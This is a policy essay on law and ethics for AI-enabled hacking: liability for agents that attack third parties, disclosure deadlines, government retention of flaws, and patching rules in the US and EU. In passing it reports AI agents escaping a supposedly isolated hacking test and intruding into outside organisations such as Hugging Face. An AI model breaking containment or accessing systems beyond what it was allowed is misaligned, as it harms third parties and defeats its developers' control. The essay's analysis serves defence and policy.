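The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their AI systems take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face attack better than computer-crime law does, because the victim would not have to prove that an employee meant to attack it. To close the gap fully, the final law would need to cover unreleased models and companies' financial losses. It should also specify whether the victim has to prove carelessness, because requiring that proof would mean the law adds much less to existing negligence law.

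The clause would not help much against ARTEX, because the operators intended those attacks.

### Finding someone to sue

A victim may not know who attacked it, or that it was attacked at all. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion, according to Mondaq's reprint of *AI Gone Rogue*. Without the developers' records, none of the victims could easily have proved which model had broken in. Requiring developers to keep those records and notify victims would therefore make any liability rule more effective.

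Misuse by an outsider can involve more parties. An attacker might download a version of DeepSeek's weights that somebody else has altered, connect it to ARTEX and run both on a rented server. Each party could blame another, since the developer released the model before it was altered, the person who altered it never chose a target, and ARTEX's author only supplied the harness. The attacker is clearly responsible but is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

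Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which must then recover the others' shares from them. This helps a victim who can identify only one responsible party. But it makes the richest party pay, even if its contribution was small. A court might not find DeepSeek at fault for an altered version of its model, and collecting on an American judgment in China would be very difficult.

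The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk advocacy group, proposes a model law making developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. Their liability would last five years after release and cover altered versions. The proposal exempts users and toolmakers, so ARTEX's author would probably not be liable. In practice, American developers would bear most of the burden, because victims could collect from them. Some would probably stop publishing weights, while attackers continued to use Chinese models.

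### Strict liability or negligence?

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison supports a stricter rule than he may have meant, because American courts usually hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim has to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm.

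Suppose a series of hacking tests has a 5% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $20 million, for an expected loss of $1 million. Better isolation would cost $400,000 and reduce the chance to 1%, which cuts the expected loss to $200,000. The isolation is worth buying because it reduces expected losses by $800,000, and under either rule a well-informed developer would buy it to avoid paying for an escape.

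The developer would then face no liability under negligence, because it had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would still pay for any escape, so the tests and the isolation would cost it $600,000 on average. If the results were worth $500,000 to the developer, it would run the tests under negligence but cancel them under strict liability. Cancelling would be right if nobody else benefited. But if the tests also gave hospitals and software makers $300,000 worth of free security information, strict liability would stop tests worth $800,000 in total, which is more than they cost.

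The best argument against strict liability for defensive tools is that it could discourage companies from offering them, since the makers receive only part of the benefit. A small firm might stop selling automated penetration tests if one mistake by its agent could bankrupt it. Negligence is hard to prove when only the developer understands the system, because a court must identify which precaution was missing.

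Strict liability makes the most sense for attacks that a developer's own agents carry out on outsiders without their consent, because the developer controls the test, can decide not to run it and can buy insurance. A negligence standard is better suited to misuse by customers, which the developer can influence but can't control. Limiting the liability of small firms that do defensive work could preserve much of that work, though some victims would then bear part of the loss.

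An uninsured company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, whichever liability rule applies. Experts at a congressional panel in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which set up an insurance system for nuclear accidents, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. Insurers might also require precautions before covering a dangerous test. They would have very little experience of such losses on which to base prices, so the first policies could be expensive or exclude the worst cases.

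### Protection for honest research

People who look for flaws to fix them can also face charges under computer-crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

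The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. A company can still sue a researcher under the CFAA, and states can enforce their own laws. Britain's Computer Misuse Act was passed without a specific defence for honest research.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith. The experts argued that nobody could be sure how the CFAA applied to services like ChatGPT.

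The policy was written for human researchers, but its definition does not exclude someone who uses an agent. A researcher who gave an agent a narrow task, watched it and reported the flaw privately would have a strong claim to protection. Someone who told an agent to search the internet for vulnerable machines and left it unsupervised would have a weak one, because the work would hardly be designed to avoid harm. The choice of tool also matters, because ARTEX's agents could stray outside the network a penetration tester had permission to attack.

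OpenAI could not easily rely on the policy for the Hugging Face attack because, although it was doing research, nobody had sent the agents to find and correct Hugging Face's flaws. Its better defence to a criminal charge is that no employee intended the access.

Congress could turn the policy into a legal defence and extend it explicitly to agents. To qualify, researchers would have to get the owner's permission or follow the owner's published rules for testing, use software that keeps the agent within those limits, and be able to stop it at any time. They would also have to keep a record of its actions and tell anyone it harmed. A volunteer could probably meet these conditions with a simple tool. The defence should cover lawsuits as well as prosecutions, since the legal costs alone could lead an honest researcher to keep a flaw secret.

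## Ethical frameworks for building and releasing such systems

Legal protection would let honest researchers look for flaws without fear of prosecution, but it would not settle what they should do with any they find. American law, for instance, generally lets a researcher who has built an exploit on their own machine publish it the same day, keep it for a year or sell it to the government. Professional codes cover such choices and apply before any harm occurs, and a profession can revise its code without waiting for a legislature.

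### Two codes for computing

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, is the fullest ethical code for computer-security research. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethics for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

- Respect for persons: people take part in research by informed consent, and researchers also consider those whom the work affects indirectly.
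- Beneficence: researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, reduce the harms and prepare for accidents.
- Justice: benefits and burdens fall fairly, and nobody becomes a target merely because they are convenient.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers find out which laws apply, explain their methods and answer for the results.

The most useful change would be to review any study that could harm people, as Dittrich and colleagues propose. American ethics boards usually ask instead whether a study involves human subjects. A test in which AI agents attack a simulated network has none, so even a university might not send it to its board, yet a test of hacking skill at OpenAI ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Asking about harm would bring such tests before a board, although *The Menlo Report* acknowledges that many boards lack the expertise to recognise technical risks.

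The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a broader code. According to its preamble, the code is for anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". Simon Fraser University's course copy includes duties to analyse a system's possible risks, build systems that are "robustly and usably secure", and access computers only with authorisation or "when compelled by the public good".

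That last exception is so broad that a researcher might claim the public good compelled them to break into a hospital's server and install a patch. The ACM's guidance therefore limits unauthorised access to exceptional cases, such as disrupting a malicious system, and calls for extraordinary precautions. Developers should not let an AI agent decide for itself when the exception applies.

### Publishing an exploit when half the users are exposed

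Suppose a researcher uses a model to build an exploit for a flaw in file-sharing software that 10,000 organisations run. The software's maker released a patch a month ago, but 5,000 of the organisations have not installed it. The researcher must decide whether to publish the exploit.

Respect for persons counts against publishing immediately, because the 5,000 organisations and the people whose files they hold have not agreed to the risk, and the researcher can't ask them all. But the software maker can warn its customers before publication.

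Beneficence requires estimating whether publishing an exploit would reduce harm. Suppose 5,000 organisations are unpatched, and attackers would break into 2% of them over the next month without the published exploit and 6% with it. Withholding the exploit would lead to 100 break-ins and publishing it to 300, unless publication prompted some organisations to patch. Publication would reduce the total only if more than 3,333 of the 5,000 patched before attackers reached them.

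AI models change this calculation. If attackers can easily build the exploit by studying the patch, the break-in rate might be 5% without publication and 6% with it. Publication would then reduce break-ins if at least 834 organisations patched in response. This is the best argument for publishing. But AI also reduces the benefit of publishing, because defenders can use it to build their own test, and a forceful warning without the exploit might prompt nearly as much patching.

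Justice is also a reason against publication, because the researcher gets the credit while the organisations that patch late, and so stay exposed for longer, are often small ones with few technical staff. Dittrich and colleagues describe the benefits of disclosure as "a function of time", because attackers may use the information faster than defenders can act on it.

Under the fourth principle, the researcher should check the relevant laws and contracts and be open about the model's part in the work. Openness doesn't require releasing the code at once. The researcher should warn users now, give the exploit privately to the maker and trusted testers, and publish it when few vulnerable systems remain. If attackers were already using the exploit widely, the researcher would have much less reason to wait.

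### The 90-day delay

Deciding whether to publish a software flaw is harder when no patch exists. Some researchers used to publish flaws immediately so that users could protect themselves and makers would feel pressure to act. Others reported them privately, and makers could ignore the reports for years. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise. It leaves users unaware of the danger while the maker writes a patch, but the maker can't delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that has hunted for zero-days since 2014, made 90 days the usual limit.

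The security analyst Himanshu Anand argues that this delay depends on four assumptions: the finder is probably alone, any other finder will also take their time, the maker has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. His own experience contradicted these assumptions, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He was the eleventh person in six weeks to report one flaw in an online shop, and a model helped him build an exploit for a different flaw from a published patch in half an hour.

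Real attackers have also moved quickly, with one group taking at most four days after disclosure to exploit a flaw that an AI agent had found in remote-access software, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which reports research by Google. But Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that VulnCheck counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that researchers had found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. The danger therefore comes mainly from a small share of flaws, which finders can't reliably pick out in advance.

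Several organisations have shortened their delays.

| Who sets the delay | Time before publication | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60, then 30, whether or not a patch exists | 60 days from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Flaws reported from January 2027 |
| GNOME, which makes free desktop software | 30 days | Flaws reported from August 2026 |
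| Linux kernel | None, if the report appears to be AI-generated | In force by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Open-ended by default | Policy of June 2025 |

Anthropic has cut its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days, though it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*). It argues that models can now help write fixes and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. OpenAI made the opposite choice, explaining in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that complex flaws may need more time and collaboration.

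Project Zero rejects Anthropic's distinction by severity because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but maintainers have limited time and should spend it on the worst flaws first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that software makers warned Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately could push them to fix the flaws it reports ahead of more severe ones. A deadline based on severity would reduce that problem.

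### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* gives both examples and notes that many reports are now valid. At GNOME, one person tracked security reports for the whole project. He planned to stop by December, and in July nobody else was doing the work, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

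No disclosure deadline can solve the problem of a project receiving more valid reports than it can fix. Suppose it receives 50 a month and can fix 20. Once the wait for a fix exceeds the deadline, about 30 flaws a month become public without a fix, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90. The longer deadline only delays the first of these disclosures, and it gives attackers more time to find each flaw independently.

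Finders therefore owe maintainers more than a delay before publishing a flaw. They should check each finding, look for duplicates and send a tested patch. Anthropic promises to include guidance with every report and, where possible, a patch or temporary protection. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, fears that maintainers will otherwise "burn out and give up". A company could also send its reports more slowly, but it would then hold a growing private list of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to attackers if stolen.

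### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies deliberately keep lists of undisclosed software flaws. An agency that finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, who can fix it for all users, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The United States decides case by case through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2008–2009. An "equity" is an interest that a department wants to protect.

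Under the rules published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies, and they have five business days to respond. If their experts can't agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security as well as intelligence agencies. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. The board reviews each undisclosed flaw every year.

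In 2017 the White House cybersecurity coordinator sorted the interests into four groups: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. Britain's GCHQ, the NSA's counterpart, runs a similar process. Its former director Robert Hannigan said Britain disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

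Disclosing a high percentage of flaws is only partly reassuring, because a single retained flaw can lead to enormous damage. In 2017 criminals used a leaked exploit, widely attributed to the NSA, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and makers coordinate disclosure, points out that the American process determines only whether the maker learns of a flaw and includes no commitment about fixing it.

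Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government's process for deciding whether to keep or report software flaws must change because AI will find so many of them. The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it, which is harder to believe once many people can run a capable model over the same code. A board that debates flaws one at a time would also struggle with thousands of them. Having the government report by default any flaw that a widely available model can find would help with both problems.

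### Weighing model capabilities in the same way

Jaya Baloo, the security executive who opposes tight access limits, cited this process to Help Net Security as an example of the weighing she wants for AI models.

Comparing the release of a model to the disclosure of a software flaw is useful, but the two differ. Disclosing a flaw can lead to a patch, after which knowing about the flaw loses most of its value to attackers. A model's hacking ability remains after release and applies to future software too. A developer can also give access to only some users, rather than to everyone or no one. And a company deciding whether to release a model has sales at stake.

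Parts of the process would still transfer well. Developers could weigh a written list of interests, include people who don't profit from the release, and set a date to reconsider the decision. A yearly review would be too slow because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

### The comparison with biology

Biologists faced a similar publication problem in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it supported publishing both, though its members were divided over one of them.

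The US government also introduced reviews that began well before publication. Under policies from 2012 and 2014, scientists at federally funded institutions had to flag work with any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins if it might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment. A committee at the institution then judged the risk, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing it. The health department also had to review some research on potential pandemic viruses. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it revised.

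AI developers could copy biology's practice of having people outside a project review it early. Biology's list of dangerous experiments would be harder to copy. Most biologists never try to make a virus more contagious, but penetration testers routinely write exploits, so a comparable list would subject much of their profession to committee review.

Exploits are easier to spread than viruses. Anyone can copy an exploit in seconds, while growing a dangerous virus takes samples, equipment and skill, and a laboratory can lock up the samples. But a software maker can sometimes patch a flaw within days, while a vaccine usually takes far longer, so security researchers have a better reason to publish than biologists do, once defenders have had time to act. The biology rules also depend heavily on public funding, whereas private investors pay for most frontier models.

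### Training agents to attack

A more controversial view is that avoiding offensive work is irresponsible. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that security has long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. Because tailored attacks took expensive human labour, attackers saved them for valuable targets. AI agents make such attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of targets, even if most attempts fail. Planning one ARTEX intrusion costs about $17 at DeepSeek's prices. At that price per attempt, an attacker who succeeded once in 100 tries would spend about $1,700 per successful intrusion.

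Since safeguards don't stop attackers who retrain open-weight models, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need their own attacking agents to predict which flaws criminals will exploit and how. They propose training these agents in cyber ranges, where a developer can directly check whether an exploit worked.

One proposed framework would impose three limits. Developers would test each version and assign it to a tier that determines where it may operate. Attacking agents would work only in isolated copies of real systems, with tamper-evident logs of everything they did. Developers would then use the results to train separate agents that detect and repair flaws, and would release only those.

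The strongest objection is that the attacking agents might not stay contained. Zhuo and colleagues argue that restricted models can leak or be copied, and they concede that keeping expert hacking ability with responsible researchers would be even harder than creating it. Five months after their preprint, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated. The defensive agents also carry some risk, since explaining the cause of a flaw is part of the work of attacking it.

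Zhuo and colleagues answer that attackers will develop these abilities anyway. That is a good reason to test existing models thoroughly in attack exercises, but a weaker reason to train a model well beyond what attackers can already get, because a leak would then give them something new. In February the paper described training agents to find zero-days as "underexplored", but by April Anthropic had Mythos Preview. A university can now learn a lot about attacks from existing models without building a stronger one.

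### How codes bind

Dittrich and colleagues recommended no enforcement mechanism. EPIC (2012), an American privacy group, objected that their principles were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights, and urged the government to follow existing privacy laws instead. The ACM can expel a member, but programmers don't need to be members to work.

Codes work mainly through organisations that researchers depend on. An employer can make a code part of a contract, a conference can reject a paper and a funder can refuse a grant. The same organisations create pressure to cut corners. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) acknowledges that competition to publish, win grants and get tenure can conflict with ethics.

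Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel's maintainers to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, although it tested the maintainers without their consent. In 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew their paper from a major security conference.

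Nobody has that kind of influence over the developer of ARTEX, who works under a pseudonym and needs no conference or research grant. Criminals have even less to lose. State hacking groups answer to governments, but most governments have published no rules for deciding which software flaws to keep secret, and the American process applies only to American agencies.

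## Rules for those who must defend

Criminals will ignore a code of conduct, but a government can require the owner of a vulnerable machine to fix it. Some specialists would therefore aim most regulation at software makers and the organisations that attackers target. The sooner defenders repair flaws, the less it matters how many an attacker's model can find. The EU and the United States already have such rules. The main difficulty with these rules is getting fixes installed, which AI has so far done little to speed up.

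### From flaw to installed fix

Several people and organisations must act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who confirms the report, writes a fix and releases it. Every organisation that uses the software must then learn of the fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on each affected machine.

Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, went through all these stages in 2026. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers had identified some of the underlying bugs in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In early August 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits, partly with frontier AI tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and the security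 firm Wiz later found the flaws independently.

The public got a fix on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif built its exploits. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that the largest hosting companies received it earlier, under an embargo that he thinks largely held. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that a working exploit leaked on 20 October and forced the release a day early. Both accounts can be right, since the secret lasted for weeks before the leak. Amazon saw some exploitation before the announcement, so at least one skilled group had probably found or stolen the details.

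Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the release and later counted millions. It was still unclear on 27 October how many had succeeded, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

Most organisations install fixes far more slowly than that. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA cited these figures from Verizon, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations did fix, so it probably understates how long flaws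 stay open.

Google has seen one group exploit an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its disclosure. If a patch came out on the day of disclosure and an organisation took 43 days to install it, that group would have 39 days to attack. Ten such flaws a year would add up to 390 days of exposure, and if AI doubled the number of discoveries, the total would be 780. Finding more flaws makes an organisation safer only if it can keep up with the patches, although the flaws already existed and an attacker might have found them first.

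### Three days to patch

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is best known for its voluntary model tests. It also tells the Defense Department, the Treasury and CISA to strengthen American defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*. One of the first results was a directive that CISA (2026) issued to federal civilian agencies on 10 June.

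For each flaw, agencies must now ask whether outsiders can reach the affected machine from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three high-risk answers are enough to trigger the deadline. Earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks.

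Agencies can postpone less urgent work in exchange. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The directive moves agencies away from ranking flaws by a standard severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, so this approach suits a period when AI finds them faster than people can fix them.

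Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. Enforcement may also be weak. CISA's previous directive, from 2021, made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

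PHP2Shell appears to meet all four criteria. Attackers began exploiting it within an hour of the patch's release, and CISA gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release, to deal with it. Even a three-day deadline would have been too late to keep out the first attackers. The top tier also depends on evidence that attackers are using the flaw, which usually means that somebody else has already been attacked. An agency that patches on time may still have an intruder in its systems, so the compulsory check is as important as the deadline.

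The directive binds only federal agencies, which must meet the new timelines by 7 December 2026. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules compulsory for its providers from the same date. Commercial customers who use the same services may also benefit.

### The European rules

The EU puts duties on both software makers and the organisations that use their software. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to office programs. From December 2027, makers may not sell such products in the EU with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The most serious breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

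Since 11 September 2026, one part of the Act has required a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours, even if nobody yet knows how to repair the flaw. The maker must give more detail within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Officials can then warn other organisations that use the product. The reports will also create a collection of unpatched flaws that spies would want to steal, so the authorities need to guard it well.

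This reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the duty to build secure products generally applies to them only if the maker substantially modifies them after December 2027. The Act will therefore do little to make a router sold in 2020 more secure.

The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations that provide services such as energy, transport, healthcare and drinking water. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. The maximum fine for essential entities that fail to comply is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. NIS2 sets no fixed deadline for installing patches and leaves out most small firms. Countries had to pass national laws to implement it by October 2024, but many were late. The European Commission, which suffered an AI-assisted intrusion in October, follows a separate regulation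 for EU institutions.

Another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires them to report major incidents and makes the most important institutions test themselves with simulated attacks at least every three years. That is a long interval, because a new model can change what attackers can do within months.

On 7 July 2026, the European Commission added a plan for AI, the *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission promises to set up a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI tools, work with the EU's cybersecurity agency on a blueprint for secure access to advanced models, and hold a competition to develop AI for cybersecurity. The plan itself does not require anyone to patch anything, because it relies on existing laws for binding duties, mainly the Cyber Resilience Act and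 NIS2. That is reasonable while the Cyber Resilience Act is only partly in force and countries are still catching up with NIS2.

### Sharing warnings

Defenders gain time if the first victim of an attack warns the others. Four sets of rules would make such reports compulsory, but only two apply so far.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours | Reporting in force since September 2026 |
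| EU NIS2 Directive | Essential and important services | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and some of their suppliers | 24 hours | Proposed |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Passed in 2022; final rule under White House review |

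The American rule has been delayed because companies objected to its scope, its cost and its overlap with other reporting duties. CISA missed its September target and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still under way in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

For now, most American companies share information voluntarily under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Suppose a bank finds an intruder and wants to tell its competitors and the government. Its lawyers might worry that customers would sue over their personal data, that talking to competitors would break antitrust law, or that a journalist could obtain the report through a freedom of information request. The law removes these risks for information about cyber threats, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term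 Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a lasting replacement. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and briefly again in early 2026, and Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026. The House included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, says any long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The defence bill's future was still uncertain on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms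 And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Another lapse might do less damage than the associations fear. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the one in 2025 appears to have had a limited effect on sharing. However, the Treasury has since started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies work together to find and patch flaws quickly. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the administration considers the project "fundamentally at risk" without the law's protections. Companies may keep sharing out of habit for a few weeks, but they are less likely to join a new scheme that could lose its legal basis every few months.

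### Should software makers pay for flaws?

Companies that write flawed software seldom pay for the attacks that follow. Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that American tort law generally doesn't make developers compensate users for economic losses caused by bad code. A company that ships early therefore gets the sales, while its customers bear most of the cost of a break-in. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that software should be as reliable and safe as other durable goods, such as appliances and vehicles.

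In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, Robert Knake, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, says that making companies pay for every harmful mistake would "kill off software development". He instead proposes a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Software makers that followed basic practices, such as using the most current and known secure version of an open-source package, would not be liable for a bad outcome, but those that ignored them would be.

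The idea of a safe harbour is older than the present models. The Biden administration planned one in 2023 and said that it "must evolve over time". Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes that passage and attacks it, questioning whether the government may tell people how to write code. In *Shields Up For Software* (2023), Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky suggested adding an "inverse safe harbor", which would make companies automatically liable for certain very bad practices. It is easier to agree on a short list of such practices than on a full description of good work.

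James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks such a scheme would be harder than it sounds because the threats keep changing. Software makers have decades of experience guarding against ordinary intrusions, but with AI, an outsider can send commands to a system and try to trick it into misbehaving. A law would have to define who is liable for that and which hardware and software comply. Jim Dempsey's proposal, which Schneier discusses in *On Software Liabilities*, runs into a related problem. Existing guides to secure development are too vague to settle a lawsuit because they describe how a company should work, not how many flaws its product may have.

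Knake's own example partly answers Mickens. A duty to use the current secure version of a package stays up to date as new versions come out, whereas a duty to use a particular scanning tool would soon be obsolete. After 21 October, a maker that bundled PHP with its product would have had to switch to the new version without any change in the law.

But PHP also shows how such a rule could fail. On 23 October the project announced a related flaw that affected even its fully patched releases, with a fix to come in the next regular version, so for a while no current release was known to be secure. To work, a safe harbour would need to give makers a few days to adopt a new version and specify what they must do when no fix exists, such as warning customers or switching off the affected feature. For tricks that work on AI systems and have no reliable remedy, the list could require little more than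 limiting what the system is allowed to do.

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a maker that failed to supply a security update within its control won't be able to escape liability by arguing that the danger appeared after the sale.

### Who pays for the repairs?

Liability doesn't help a volunteer who has no money to lose and no time to write a patch. PHP brings in billions for the companies that rely on it, but Whittaker describes its foundation as massively underfunded, with bug reports rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it was setting up a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. Such grants cost little compared with an emergency like October's.

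The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to do this on a larger scale. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for public funding of open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and infrastructure operators such as local utilities. CSIS also wants large technology companies to provide tools and expertise. Attacks on water systems in several states in July strengthen the case for helping utilities. A town that supplies water to 5,000 people can't hire a security team, and fining it would only take money away from the repairs.

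CSIS wants help for defenders in addition to rules on models. It supports the 30-day review of new models before release, and wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, a thorough search for flaws across government and civilian networks. People would then need to act on the results. A utility that receives a list of 500 flaws and can fix ten a month mainly needs to know which ten to fix first.

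House Republicans proposed smaller measures in November. One bill would let CISA bring in AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Another would create a board to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents. The board's findings would not expose anyone to liability, which should make victims more willing to talk.

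### Machines that nobody can patch

Some systems will never get a fix. The PHP project patched its supported versions and made an exception for three old ones, but it offered nothing for version 7.3 and earlier. Scans found about 884,000 machines on the internet running version 8.1 or older. Many of them can use the patches for the three old versions, but the oldest need a newer version of PHP, which may break the websites they run.

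An owner who can't patch a system can take it offline. British ministers did this with 32 government services in October, largely as a precaution while staff applied updates. The US National Security Agency advised the same for vulnerable systems that owners couldn't patch promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). Owners can take a government website offline for a day without much harm, but not the controls of a water plant.

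Filtering hostile traffic is less drastic. Cloudflare had protection against PHP2Shell running about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers. This protected websites whose owners had done nothing, though attackers quickly began varying their requests to get past the filters. For industrial equipment, the better precaution is usually to keep it off the internet and separate from the office network. A regulator that measured only how fast organisations patch would give them no credit for such precautions.

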